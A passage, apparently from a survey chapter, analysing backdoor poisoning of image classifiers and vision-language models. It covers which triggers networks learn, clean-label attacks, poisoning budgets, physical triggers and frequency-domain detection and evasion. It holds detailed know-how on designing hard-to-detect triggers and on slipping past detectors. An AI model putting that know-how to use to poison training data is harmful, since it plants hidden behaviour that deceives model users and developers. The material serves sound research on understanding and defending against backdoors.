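Yang and colleagues distinguish between constructing a pattern that stands out and getting a network to learn it. Their mathematics covers only the construction. Whether a network learns to associate the pattern with a label also depends on how many images are altered and how the network is trained, and the researchers leave that question to experiment.

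Their comparison of patterns at equal strength shows why the distinction matters. Each network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 images altered at a strength of 10/255. For patterns that use only the two extreme values, the formula's score depends only on the share of neighbouring pairs that contain one light and one dark pixel. The middle column gives that share, calculated from each pattern's shape.

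| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs that differ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, single pixels | 100% | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 48% | 33.93% |
| Random light and dark pixels | about 50% | 4.15% |

The pattern with the highest score also has the highest success rate, as the account predicts. But the other four have almost the same score, and their success rates range from 4% to 84%. The smoothness assumption is only an approximation, so their true separability may differ more than the scores in the middle column do. Even so, the result for random pixels suggests that the formula leaves something out. A detector with a separate weight for every pixel could match a random arrangement, but a convolutional network would need to detect it by combining small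 filters that it reuses across the image. A regular pattern gives those filters the same signal at each repetition. This doesn't explain why vertical stripes did so much better than horizontal ones, which are the same pattern rotated 90 degrees.

The researchers measured Σ from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and searched by computer for the most separable pattern. When the three colour channels could vary independently, the pattern had a success rate of only 10.23%. When all three had to change by the same amount, the rate was 93.48%, and the pattern resembled an irregular checkerboard. Photographs vary little in some combinations of colour, so a change in those combinations scores highly for separability, but the networks seldom learned to use it.

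The attack's success rate also depends on the network, although D is the same for every network. With 20 altered images, the rate was 98.83% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 35.77% for a small vision transformer. With 100, the transformer's rate rose to 53.58%. Yang and colleagues think transformers trained from scratch may need more data than CIFAR-10 provides. On IN-100, Swin-T, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, reached 79.21%, close to the convolutional networks' rates.

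### When a more visible trigger teaches less

Two theories connect low natural variation to successful backdoors more directly, though both assume that the attacker relabels the altered samples. For data that follow a bell curve, Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove that the best trigger of a given size points in the direction where clean data vary least. They also simulated two classes of points in two dimensions and found that errors on triggered points were lowest when the trigger was at right angles to the line joining the class averages. Clean data also varied least in that direction, so the simulation alone can't show which of the two properties helped.

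In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in a different way, for simple classifiers trained on about as many images as there are pixel values in each image. They checked it with a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the training set poisoned. Of the equally strong triggers they tried, those along low-variance directions worked best.

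They also found a limit to the idea that a more separable trigger is always better. They varied the strength α of the trigger in training and kept it fixed in testing. In the simplest case, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger follows

$$\text{trigger weight} \;\propto\; \frac{\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where B and C are positive and don't depend on α. The weight rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned samples easy to fit with only a small weight on it, so training stops increasing the weight. At test time, the weaker trigger then has little effect. The ResNet-18 showed the same rise and fall with a corner patch two pixels wide.

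Wang, Kundu and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a larger trigger makes an attack more successful. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a corner patch, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 increased the success rate from 87% to 99%. The two results are compatible because their theory uses the same trigger in training and testing. The network may give a larger trigger less weight per unit of strength, but the trigger in the test image is also larger.

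### How trigger strength trades off against the number of samples

In September 2026, Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated exactly how strong a trigger must be when an attacker poisons fewer samples. Their model has two classes with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The attacker takes a fraction π of the first class, adds a trigger αv, and relabels those samples as the second class. Since the classes are of equal size, the poisoning rate is π/2. The classifier is a single quadratic neuron, which combines a weighted sum with the square of one learned feature:

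$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

A positive result means the first class and a negative one the second. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the squared error.

If the features are fixed, the squared term drops out and the classifier is linear. Training gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a test sample moves it a distance α in that direction, which shifts the output towards the target class by an amount proportional to πα².

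If the features are learned, the neuron's feature direction u lines up with Σ⁻¹v, the weights of the best detector from earlier in this section. The squared feature is then about α² for a triggered sample, and training gives it a coefficient β proportional to πα². The push is therefore proportional to πα⁴.

To keep the attack success rate constant as π shrinks, α must grow enough to keep this push constant.

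| | Push towards the target class | Trigger strength needed | With 100 times fewer poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | πα² | proportional to π^(−1/2) | 10 times stronger |
| Learned features | πα⁴ | proportional to π^(−1/4) | about 3.2 times stronger |

These laws hold when poisoned samples are rare and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π². Learning features makes the attacker's highest possible success rate easier to reach but doesn't raise it. That rate stays below 100% however strong the trigger is.

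Seddik and Seddik set u to its ideal direction to keep the mathematics exact. When they trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. To check the laws, they measured the averages and covariances of pairs of classes from three image datasets, such as ships and birds in CIFAR-10, and drew artificial samples with the same statistics. The required trigger strengths followed slopes close to −1/2 and −1/4. They also trained a neural network in two ways, with its features nearly fixed and with them free to change. The second needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate they tried.

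The trigger's direction enters both laws through a single number:

$$T = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

The required trigger strength α is proportional to 1/T, and αT is the same quantity as D. If clean data vary along v with standard deviation σ, then T = 1/σ, so T is large where clean data vary little. A direction with a standard deviation of 10 has T = 0.1, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 has T = 2, so the trigger must be 20 times stronger in the first. The paper's wording appears to reverse this, since it describes T as large in directions where the data already vary and says weaker triggers are enough there. The formula agrees with the theories of Wang, Kundu and colleagues and of Flynn and colleagues. The image-based experiments used the direction of greatest variation as the trigger, which by the formula requires the greatest strength. This choice doesn't affect the two slopes,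 because T only changes the required strength by a constant factor.

The relabelling in the model matters more for clean-label poisoning. The content of a correctly labelled image already fits its label, so the two budget laws don't apply to clean-label attacks without a new derivation.

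## Why the network learns the trigger when the image already fits its label

The fourth premise, that training will give the trigger enough weight to override the content of other images, is the hardest to satisfy. When labels are correct, the image content already predicts them, so training tends to put less weight on the trigger. A simple model shows how large this effect can be.

### How much the label leaves for the trigger to explain

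Suppose a network adds up the evidence that a picture shows an airplane. The visible content contributes an amount c, which is negative if the picture looks like something else, and the trigger contributes t. The network turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+t)}}$$

With the usual loss, −log p, each marked image labelled "airplane" pushes t upwards during training by an amount proportional to

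$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = 1 - p$$

If the picture clearly shows an airplane, with c = 5, the network already gives that class a probability of 99.3%, and the push on the trigger is 0.007. If the content suggests another class, with c = −3, the probability is 4.7% and the push is 0.95, more than a hundred times as strong. As t grows, the probability p approaches 1 and the push shrinks toward 0.

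At test time, the trigger must outweigh a clearly visible frog, for which c might be −5. The table shows how much evidence the trigger gains if training stops once each marked image reaches a probability of 99%, which requires total evidence of about 4.6.

| Marked training image, labelled "airplane" | Content c | Trigger t after training | Total for a marked frog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
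| Clear airplane | 5 | 0 | −5 | Not airplane |
| Airplane buried in noise | 0 | 4.6 | −0.4 | Not airplane |
| Airplane altered to look like another class to a network | −3 | 7.6 | 2.6 | Airplane |
| Frog with a false label | −5 | 9.6 | 4.6 | Airplane |

The numbers are only an illustration, and in a real network c also changes during training. But they show why false labels work so well. To fit a mislabelled frog image, the network must let the mark outweigh the frog's features, which is also what must happen when the backdoor is used later. Correctly labelled images don't force the network to learn this.

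### The plain mark mostly fails

Turner and colleagues' experiments follow this pattern closely. They first confirmed that 75 mislabelled images were enough for a reliable backdoor on CIFAR-10. They then put the same corner mark only on images that already belonged to the target class. They tried each of the ten classes as the target and altered 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 of its images.

The backdoor largely failed when the marked images had correct labels. Even with 1,250 marked images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. Turner and colleagues point out that the mark appears on only a small fraction of the training set, which further weakens its link to the label.

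### Making the content harder to learn

If a network learns little from the trigger because the image content already predicts the label, making the content less useful for prediction should strengthen the backdoor. Turner and colleagues tested this by altering each picture before adding the trigger. In one version, they kept the label the same and made small adversarial changes, computed on a separate network, that made the picture harder to classify correctly.

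With airplane as the target class and only 75 altered images, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 70% at the medium and high strengths tested. Strength was set by one of two limits. The first capped the change to any single pixel value at 8, 16 or 32 brightness levels. The second capped the total change at 300, 600 or 1,200, which would be about 5, 11 or 22 levels per value if spread evenly.

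However, the stronger settings don't always meet the clean-label condition. At the lowest strengths, the pictures looked much like the originals even side by side. At medium strength, a few appeared to show a different class, and at high strength many did. The 70% result therefore comes from sets in which at least a few labels no longer looked right. Turner and colleagues chose the weakest total change for their tests on all ten classes. With 75 or more images, it still gave a much higher success rate than the plain mark for almost every class.

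Making an image harder to classify also makes it easier for software to flag. When Turner and colleagues ran the label filter described earlier on a set that included adversarially altered images, one altered image was among the 20 that fit their labels worst. But its label still looked correct, so a person checking the flagged images for wrong labels would have had no reason to remove it.

The strength of the mark also mattered. With a fainter mark, the attack had substantial success on the dog class when 300 or more images were altered, but almost none with 20 or 75. Among the faint marks, stronger ones worked better.

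### Why hiding the content is not enough

Weakening the content is only part of the explanation. If it were all that mattered, training images with nothing recognisable except the mark would work best. Turner and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the dog images before marking them. A little noise improved the attack, but heavy noise sharply reduced its success.

Their explanation is that heavy noise hides the picture's content, so the mark has nothing to outweigh. A small weight on the mark is then enough to fit the label, but it is too small to override a clearly visible frog later. This case is the second row of the table above.

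A comparison with image blending supports this explanation. Turner and colleagues used a generative network, which produces pictures from lists of numbers, to move each training image part of the way towards another class. Moving it less than a fifth of the way gave results similar to those from the plain mark. Moving it a fifth of the way or more helped considerably when they altered 300 images, but the adversarial changes usually worked better, especially at high strength.

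Blending smooths away the features of the original class without adding strong features of another. Adversarial changes add evidence for the wrong class, so the network can fit the label only if the mark outweighs that evidence. Turner and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, which the noise experiment supports, but they did not measure how much weight the networks gave to the mark or the content.

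When training included augmentation with random flips and crops, a mark in one corner almost always failed, because these changes can move or remove it. When the researchers placed the mark in all four corners, augmentation often raised the attack's success rate. They suggest that the varied images made the classes harder to learn, so the network relied more on the mark.

### When every image in the class carries the mark

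Clean accuracy was unaffected in these experiments until Turner and colleagues altered all 5,000 images of the target class. It then fell by up to 10 percentage points. The researchers found that this happened because the network got every unmarked image of the target class wrong, and those images make up 10% of the test set.

When 1,250 of the 5,000 airplanes carry the mark, the network must still recognise the other 3,750 by their content. When all of them carry it, the network can identify the class from the mark alone, and a missing mark is evidence against the class. This is an extreme case of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to learn a simple pattern that fits the labels even when a more complicated one would be more reliable.

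A useful backdoor therefore needs unmarked images of the target class as well as marked ones. The network learns to respond to the trigger from the marked images, and the unmarked ones keep it accurate when the trigger is absent.

### Three ways a trigger can become learnable

Besides weakening the content, an attacker can make the trigger more distinctive. The checkerboard of Yang and colleagues worked with 20 altered images with otherwise intact content, which seems to contradict the first row of the table. It probably worked because the network cannot yet recognise airplanes early in training, so p is low and the push on the trigger is strong. A pattern that is easy to separate from ordinary photographs can then gain weight before the network learns to predict the label from the content.

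The trigger can then keep that weight. In a clean-label set, the mark appears only on airplanes labelled "airplane", so no training image lowers t in the simple model above. A natural shortcut such as a grassy background also appears in some images of other classes, and those images reduce its weight.

The remaining method is to use a feature that the network would learn anyway. If a trigger contains features typical of airplanes, training on unmarked airplanes already gives it some weight. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) builds a clean-label attack from examples of the target class alone, whereas earlier attacks required knowledge of the whole training set. It reports high success across datasets and models, and with physical versions of the trigger.

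The fourth premise therefore holds for a pattern that predicts the label only if the image's content is hard to learn, the trigger is easy to learn, or the trigger resembles something useful. These conditions can also be combined, as when Turner and colleagues used a high-contrast mark with weakened content.

### How common, how reliable and how easy to extract

How predictive a pattern is can mean how common it is among images of its class, or how reliable it is, meaning how often an image that contains it belongs to that class. Explanations of shortcuts often treat these two properties as one. Neither measures how easily a network can extract the pattern from the pixels.

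Clean-label triggers are usually rare but fully reliable, while most natural shortcuts are common and less reliable. Patched-MNIST, a standard test set for research on shortcuts, is a useful comparison because its shortcut, a 3×3-pixel patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits, looks like a trigger. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

| Pattern | Share of its class with the pattern | Share of images with the pattern that belong to the class |
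|---|---|---|
| Corner patch in Patched-MNIST | 95% | about 95% |
| Corner mark on 300 CIFAR-10 airplanes | 6% | 100% |
| Corner mark on all 5,000 airplanes | 100% | 100% |

The patch and the marks are all small and sharp-edged, so they are about equally easy to extract. They differ mainly in how common they are, so a theory of why networks learn the patch may not explain why they learn the rare mark. Two accounts from 2026 show where the difference matters.

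### A kernel theory of dominant features

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study the case in which a shortcut affects most of the training images. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table that records how much a small training step on one image changes the network's output on another. The table breaks down into independent patterns of output, called eigenvectors, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. In very wide networks trained with squared error, the remaining error along each pattern shrinks with training time τ as

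$$e^{-\eta\lambda\tau}$$

where η is the learning rate. Patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first.

Lim and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values. They model the images as clusters. Cluster k contains a share π_k of the images, its centre lies at a distance m_k from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. If the centres lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue for cluster k and the final weight on its direction are

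$$\lambda_k = V + \pi_k m_k^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{V + \pi_k m_k^2}$$

Larger clusters therefore have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their features faster and ultimately gives them more weight. Experiments confirmed parts of this in more realistic networks. In a small convolutional network trained on Patched-MNIST, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended on the corner patch. In another network, the patch became easier to learn as its width increased from one pixel to seven.

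They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and celebrities, where the background or the person's sex partly predicts the label. Labels based on these shortcuts matched both the kernel's leading patterns and the network's predictions on the test images better than the true labels did. They matched the predictions better partly because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting those predictions.

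The formulas, applied directly to a trigger, predict that the backdoor will fail. A mark on 300 of 50,000 images has π = 0.006, so it adds very little to the eigenvalue. The mark would need to be about nine times as strong as a feature found in half of the images to add as much, since √(0.5/0.006) ≈ 9.1. This agrees with the weak response to the plain corner mark.

The formula for the weight also suggests how a rare trigger might succeed. If V is close to zero, the weight becomes 1/m_k and the cluster's size no longer matters. Lim and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a small network on tight clusters of points in two dimensions. Changing the clusters' relative sizes did not move the boundary between classes. Their model assumes the same variance in all directions, but real photographs vary much less in some directions than in others, which the checkerboard exploits. A trigger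 in a low-variance direction should be weakened less by being rare.

The theory leaves out the main difficulty of correct labels, which is that the image's ordinary content also predicts the label. With perpendicular cluster centres, the marked airplanes would share no content with the unmarked ones, so nothing would compete with the mark as a predictor. Lim and colleagues also measure how well a feature predicts the label by averaging its agreement with the label over all images. With two equal classes, a mark on 6% of one class scores only 0.06, compared with 0.90 for the Patched-MNIST patch, even though every marked image has the label that the mark predicts. The score is low because the measure combines how common a feature is with how reliable it is, and a trigger is very reliable but very rare.

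### Shortcuts as strategies in a game

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list backdoor patches as an example of a shortcut. They define a core feature as one that takes the same value for two images exactly when their labels match. They call one feature a shortcut relative to another if the network wrongly relies more on the first when the two disagree.

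One analysis treats training images as players in a game. Each image can push the network's parameters towards using the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which all the images push towards the core feature and one in which they all push towards the shortcut.

According to this account, features that explain more of the variation between images have an early advantage. After that, using the whole training set for every step favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the core feature. The researchers found a similar pattern with digits whose colour partly predicted the label. The network learned colour first and digit shape later. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour, and adding noise to the images increased it.

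The noise result resembles the improvement Turner and colleagues got from mild noise. In both cases, noise made the intended content harder to use but left a simpler cue available.

Other parts of the account apply less well to a rare mark. Li and colleagues assume that every image contains both features and can train the network to use either. If only 300 of 50,000 images carry a mark, the rest cannot train the network to use it, so the outcome in which every image trains the network to use the shortcut cannot occur. A rare mark also explains little of the variation between images. A feature that is present in a fraction π of the images and absent from the rest has variance π(1 − π), which is 0.25 for a feature in half of the images and about 0.006 for the mark.

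The result for small batches is also a poor guide to backdoors. Turner and colleagues trained with batches of 50, so with 300 marked images only about 26% of batches would contain any, yet backdoors still formed. In the coloured digits, colour sometimes contradicts the label, and a network must use shape to fit those exceptions. A clean-label trigger never contradicts the label in training, so the network can learn both the core feature and the trigger.

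Both theories fit triggers that are common in the target class well. When Turner and colleagues marked the whole class, the mark became as common as a natural shortcut, and the network relied on it instead of the image's content, as the theories would predict. For rare triggers, the theories help explain why a weak mark fails but not why a distinctive one succeeds.

### Room for a second rule

A network also needs enough capacity to learn the trigger alongside the ordinary task. Manoj and Blum (2021) formalize this as memorization capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. For a given type of classifier and a correct rule for ordinary data, memorization capacity is the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that such a classifier could label in any way while still following the rule on ordinary data. One group might be all frog images with a particular mark.

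In their setting, where the attacker mislabels marked examples, a backdoor is possible if and only if this capacity is at least one for the marks the attacker can use. A capacity of k allows k different triggers at once.

If a linear classifier's data have d dimensions but ordinary examples vary in only s of them, its capacity is at least d − s, because it can use the remaining dimensions without changing its output on ordinary examples. For instance, if CIFAR-10 images varied in only 1,000 of their 3,072 dimensions, at least 2,072 would be free. With enough spare dimensions, even a randomly chosen direction can work as a trigger. But if ordinary data fill a solid region of the full d-dimensional space, linear classifiers of a certain kind have no spare capacity, and no backdoor of this type can succeed.

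Manoj and Blum also prove that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not grow with the number of clean ones. If there are enough poisoned examples, their share of the dataset can therefore approach zero as the dataset grows.

Their proof that capacity is sufficient relies on false labels. To fit every training example, a learner must label the mislabelled frogs "airplane", which the correct rule doesn't do. In a clean-label set, the correct rule also fits every marked airplane, so a learner could reach zero training error without a backdoor. Capacity should still be necessary, because a network without room for the backdoor can't learn it, whatever the labels. But when the labels are correct, something else must cause training to produce a classifier with the backdoor rather than one without it.

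### Memorising a marker or learning a feature

A backdoor works on pictures that the network has never seen, so the network must have done more than memorise its training images. For this reason, it can be misleading to say that a network memorises a trigger, as researchers often do. The network might memorise an arbitrary marker, such as a particular arrangement of nine pixels, or it might learn a meaningful feature that it can recognise from different angles and in different lighting.

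Physical triggers are a good test because a real object never looks exactly the same twice. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) uses ordinary objects, such as facial accessories, as triggers. The attacker makes faint changes to a few images of the target class, designed to affect training as photographs of another class with the object would. The object itself never appears in the training images. Distillation here means condensing what a network would learn from a larger set of images into a few.

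Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) give detailed results in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier version of the study. They photographed ten volunteers wearing seven accessories and trained a network to recognise the people. They wanted it to mistake one chosen person for another when the chosen person wore sunglasses. Their attack success rate therefore covers only photographs of that person with the trigger, rather than photographs from every other class.

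As a baseline, they added correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the sunglasses. The success rate was zero for four of the five pairs of people they tried, even at a class poisoning rate of 10%. The network could recognise the target person without the sunglasses, much as it could recognise a marked airplane. For the fifth pair, the success rate reached 81.5%, apparently because the target person's own glasses resembled the sunglasses.

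Faint changes worked much better. At a class poisoning rate of 5% and a perturbation bound of 16/255, the most effective method had success rates between 85% and 99.4% for the five pairs. When the bound was halved to 8/255, the rates for four of the pairs fell to between 0% and 23%.

A tennis ball trigger made the network mistake cats for other animals only 5% to 13% of the time, even under the stronger settings that worked for sunglasses. Dao and colleagues suggest that sunglasses hide the eyes and nose, which the network needs to recognise a face, whereas a ball leaves most of the cat visible. A comparison of two people supports this. When the network had no backdoor, sunglasses made the first person much harder to recognise than the second, and the backdoor worked on 99.0% of the first person's photographs and 86.8% of the second's. A trigger can therefore succeed partly because it hides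 competing features at test time, as well as because the network learned to rely on it in training.

Size alone did not determine which accessory worked best. For one pair of people, a fake beard reached 97.8%, while a face mask, which covers more of the face, reached only 58.5%. For another pair, the mask reached 93.7% and the beard 71.1%.

To find out what the faint changes contained, the researchers adapted the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that looked mislabelled. They removed every photograph of the person whom the attack was meant to disguise, gave that person's name to the altered photographs of the target person, and trained a new network. It recognised 75% of the disguised person's real photographs, although none had been in its training data. It did not give that name to any of 200 photographs of strangers, so it wasn't using the name for every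 unfamiliar face.

This is good evidence that the altered images carried features of the missing person. But this test allowed changes of up to 32 levels, twice the largest bound in the main comparison, so fainter changes may carry less. When the researchers magnified the changes, they could also make out the shapes of the trigger objects.

The trained networks sometimes responded to objects that resembled the trigger. When the trigger was a fake beard, lookalike objects on the same person set off the backdoor in 50.8% of photographs, compared with only 0.7% when it was sunglasses. Other people wearing the real trigger set off the backdoor 12.5% of the time with the beard and 13.9% with the sunglasses. The response to the beard was broad enough to suggest a general feature, while the response to sunglasses was much more specific.

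Dao and colleagues conclude that their attack works through learned features, whereas digital triggers rely on memorisation. In the 2026 version, they add that the clean-label method outperformed dirty-label attacks in difficult physical conditions, which would make sense if the altered images taught a feature that persists when the scene changes. They probably draw too sharp a contrast with digital triggers. A trigger of the *Narcissus* type is digital but uses features of the target class, and a convolutional network can detect a regular checkerboard with the same filters it uses for other fine detail. An arbitrary corner mark is the clearest case of a memorised marker, and it also needed the most help when the labels were correct.

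### When the label is a caption

Models that connect images with text learn from captions instead of class names. A caption may mention several objects, their number and what they are doing, so it can be partly right. It also leaves most of the picture undescribed. In this setting, poisoning is clean-label if the caption still acceptably describes the altered image.

*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language models, which take an image, often with a question, and reply in text. In the main test, the backdoored model describes people as dogs whenever the trigger is present. Given an image of three people sitting at a table, it might report three dogs sharing a meal. The attacker changes only the training images, not their captions.

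Guo and colleagues tried five clean-label methods developed for classifiers, including *Narcissus*, on four captioning models, and none exceeded a 15% success rate. They argue that such methods capture only enough information to indicate a class, whereas a captioning model learns from much richer content.

One method uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the method steers the result towards the features of an image that contains the trigger and towards the text that describes it. This is a form of the borrowed-feature approach, since the altered picture keeps its caption but takes on features of a different picture.

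| Method | Writing captions | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five earlier clean-label methods | 7–15% | 5–14% |
| Guo and colleagues | 84–88% | 84–86% |
| Four dirty-label methods | 88–95% | 88–94% |
| Shadowcast, a subtler dirty-label method | 56–58% | 63–66% |

These results used a poisoning rate of 5%. At 2%, the new method reached about 60% on one of the models. The choice of trigger made a moderate difference in the captioning test, where a pattern designed to disrupt the match between images and text reached 84%, an ordinary patch 78%, and random noise 74%. So even a simple patch could work with correct captions when the training images carried suitable features.

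An attack counts as successful if the word "dog" appears in the output. Some photographs of people also contain real dogs, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often models without a backdoor say "dog", so the success figures may include a few mentions of real dogs. On clean images, the attack also lowered a standard score for caption quality, from 131.2 to 121.1 on one model but by only about one point on another.

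It is less certain whether people would accept the altered pictures. Guo and colleagues change only the regions that matter most for recognising the content, which avoids visible noise in the background. They aim for pictures that look natural rather than nearly identical to the originals, and they support this with examples and similarity scores, not a test with people. Changing the main object is also risky because captions are most likely to describe it.

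A text-to-image model takes text as input rather than an image, so the trigger has to be in the text. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* presents a clean-label attack that adds nearly invisible noise to the training images and rewords their captions without changing the meaning. The trigger combines particular synonyms with a particular sentence structure. The paper reports a high success rate with little loss of normal function. A person who checks such a pair reads the caption for its meaning and finds that it matches the picture, but the model can also learn from the choice and order of the words.

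## Whether triggers have to be high-frequency

The checkerboard trigger needs very few altered images, and it varies only at the highest frequency an image can hold. Results like this suggest the stronger claim that backdoors work because their triggers lie in fine detail, which networks use and people miss. If that were true, a trigger made only of coarse shading would fail.

### Excess fine detail in eight triggers

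The best-known support for the thesis comes from Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. They analysed images with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG compression also uses. It rewrites a picture g of N by N pixels as a sum of cosine waves, in which the strength of each wave is

$$D(k_x,k_y) = w(k_x)\,w(k_y)\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} g(x,y)\cos\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(x+\tfrac12\big)k_x\Big]\cos\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(y+\tfrac12\big)k_y\Big]$$

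k_x and k_y are the numbers of half-cycles across and down the picture, and the factors w only set the scale. In a 32-pixel picture, a wave with k_x = 1 goes from light to dark once, while a wave with k_x = 31 switches between light and dark at every pixel.

Zeng and colleagues examined eight triggers from earlier attacks and explained why each one adds fine detail.

| Trigger | Source of the fine detail |
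|---|---|
| White square, second small square, small natural picture, changes to a few pixels | Small marks contain many high frequencies |
| Watermark | Its pattern is unrelated to the pixels around it |
| Hello Kitty picture blended over the image | Mixing two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more |
| Faint changes over the whole image | The pattern itself is high-frequency |
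| Artificial facial feature, such as a smile | The image generator leaves traces when it enlarges its output |

They tested seven of these triggers on CIFAR-10 and six on PubFig, a collection of face photographs. For each trigger, images containing it had stronger high frequencies on average than clean images. The results were similar on two collections of road sign images.

The explanation for the blended picture is probably incomplete. A weighted average of two unrelated photographs with ordinary spectra has no excess high frequencies, so the excess may come from the cartoon's sharp edges.

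A trigger's spectrum shows which frequencies it contains, but not which of them a network learns. For example, a network could respond to a white square's low frequencies instead of its high ones.

### A detector that reads frequencies

Zeng and colleagues used the excess high-frequency content to build a detector. They trained a classifier on the cosine transforms of images to separate clean images from copies with generic alterations, such as random rectangles, noise, shadows and faint blends with other images. None of the eight triggers appeared in its training data. For comparison, they trained another detector on the images' pixels.

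Half of the test images carried a trigger. The table averages results over the triggers tested on each dataset. GTSRB is a dataset of German road sign images.

| Dataset | Triggers found, frequencies | Accuracy, frequencies | Triggers found, pixels | Accuracy, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 26.3% | 62.2% |
| GTSRB | 98.1% | 93.0% | 36.4% | 60.4% |
| PubFig | 99.5% | 98.1% | 79.1% | 56.0% |

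The frequency-based detector found an average of 98.5% of the images with triggers across all 20 tests. The pixel-based detector seems to have done fairly well on faces, but it also flagged about two thirds of the clean photographs.

The frequency-based detector transferred less well to new datasets. After training on CIFAR-10, it still found 96% to 100% of the triggers on German road signs, but its overall accuracy was only about 68%, which implies that it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Ordinary road signs evidently have a different spectrum from CIFAR-10 photographs, and the detector often misclassified that difference as tampering.

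Further training on 100 clean road signs and 100 altered ones raised accuracy to 89–94% for six of the seven triggers. But for the blended cartoon, the share of triggers found fell from 96% to 46%.

The detector received the whole spectrum, so even the 98.5% figure is not direct evidence about high frequencies. The detector also needed some complexity to find small marks in small pictures. On CIFAR-10, a detector that only added up weighted frequencies found 28% of the white squares, while a network with six convolutional layers found 90.5%.

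A faint high-frequency trigger can also evade a detector designed to find high-frequency triggers. Yang and colleagues tested one such detector, FREAK, on their checkerboard trigger. FREAK flagged 49% of the CIFAR-10 test images with the trigger and 14% of the clean ones.

### Triggers designed to be smooth

Zeng and colleagues also provided evidence that triggers don't have to be high-frequency by making some without excess high-frequency content. Their simplest method was to pass random patches and natural pictures through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. Five triggers made this way had an average attack success rate of 75.54% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy averaged 76.29%, compared with 85.50% for a network trained without poisoning.

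They then used a trained network to search for a smooth pattern that pushed many images towards one class. This trigger had a success rate of 97.25%, with a clean accuracy of 84.54%. A similar trigger for road signs reached 97.86%. Both experiments used false labels and a poisoning rate of 10%.

On CIFAR-10, the network learned the smooth trigger well before it learned the ordinary task. The trigger's success rate reached about 95% within one pass through the training data, when the network's training accuracy was still below 30%. But the search had selected a pattern that already influenced a trained network, so the trigger relied partly on useful features. An arbitrary smooth pattern may not be as easy to learn.

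It is also unclear how easily people would overlook these triggers. Zeng and colleagues consider their trigger hard to detect both by eye and in its frequency spectrum, while *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes the triggers this technique produces as "smooth but visible".

A smooth trigger can still leave a recognisable spectrum. The detector for German road signs found only 55% of images with the smooth trigger at first, but 86% after further training on examples of it. Excess fine detail is therefore only one way a trigger can differ from ordinary images.

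### A coarse trigger with correct labels

A coarse pattern had already worked in a clean-label attack two years earlier. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a brightness ramp to handwritten digits that rose steadily from almost nothing at the left edge to 30 levels at the right. Such a ramp has almost no fine detail, since nearly 99% of its variation belongs to the coarsest horizontal wave of the cosine transform.

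Barni and colleagues tried four digits as the target class. With the ramp on 40% of that class's images, the attack success rate was between 69% and 91%. When they doubled the ramp's strength at test time only, the success rate rose to between 86% and 99%. Clean accuracy stayed above 97%. With the ramp on 20% of the class's images, the success rate ranged from 23% to 77%, and it dropped quickly at lower percentages.

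They chose the ramp because the digits appear on a nearly uniform dark background, where a gradual change in brightness is hard for people to see but easy for a network to detect. Even a faint ramp has a high separability D if coarse brightness varies little between clean images.

Barni and colleagues found that the network had difficulty detecting the ramp in photographs of road signs, which are complex and textured, so they used a wave with six cycles across the picture. This wave was still much coarser than the finest possible one, since a 32-pixel image can hold 16 cycles. The network learned the wave, but in many cases it had to be much stronger at test time to change the network's answer.

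The frequency that makes a trigger distinctive therefore depends on the images around it. Şirin and colleagues also found low-frequency shortcuts in texture tasks, which shows that networks can rely heavily on coarse patterns.

### Why an attacker might prefer low frequencies

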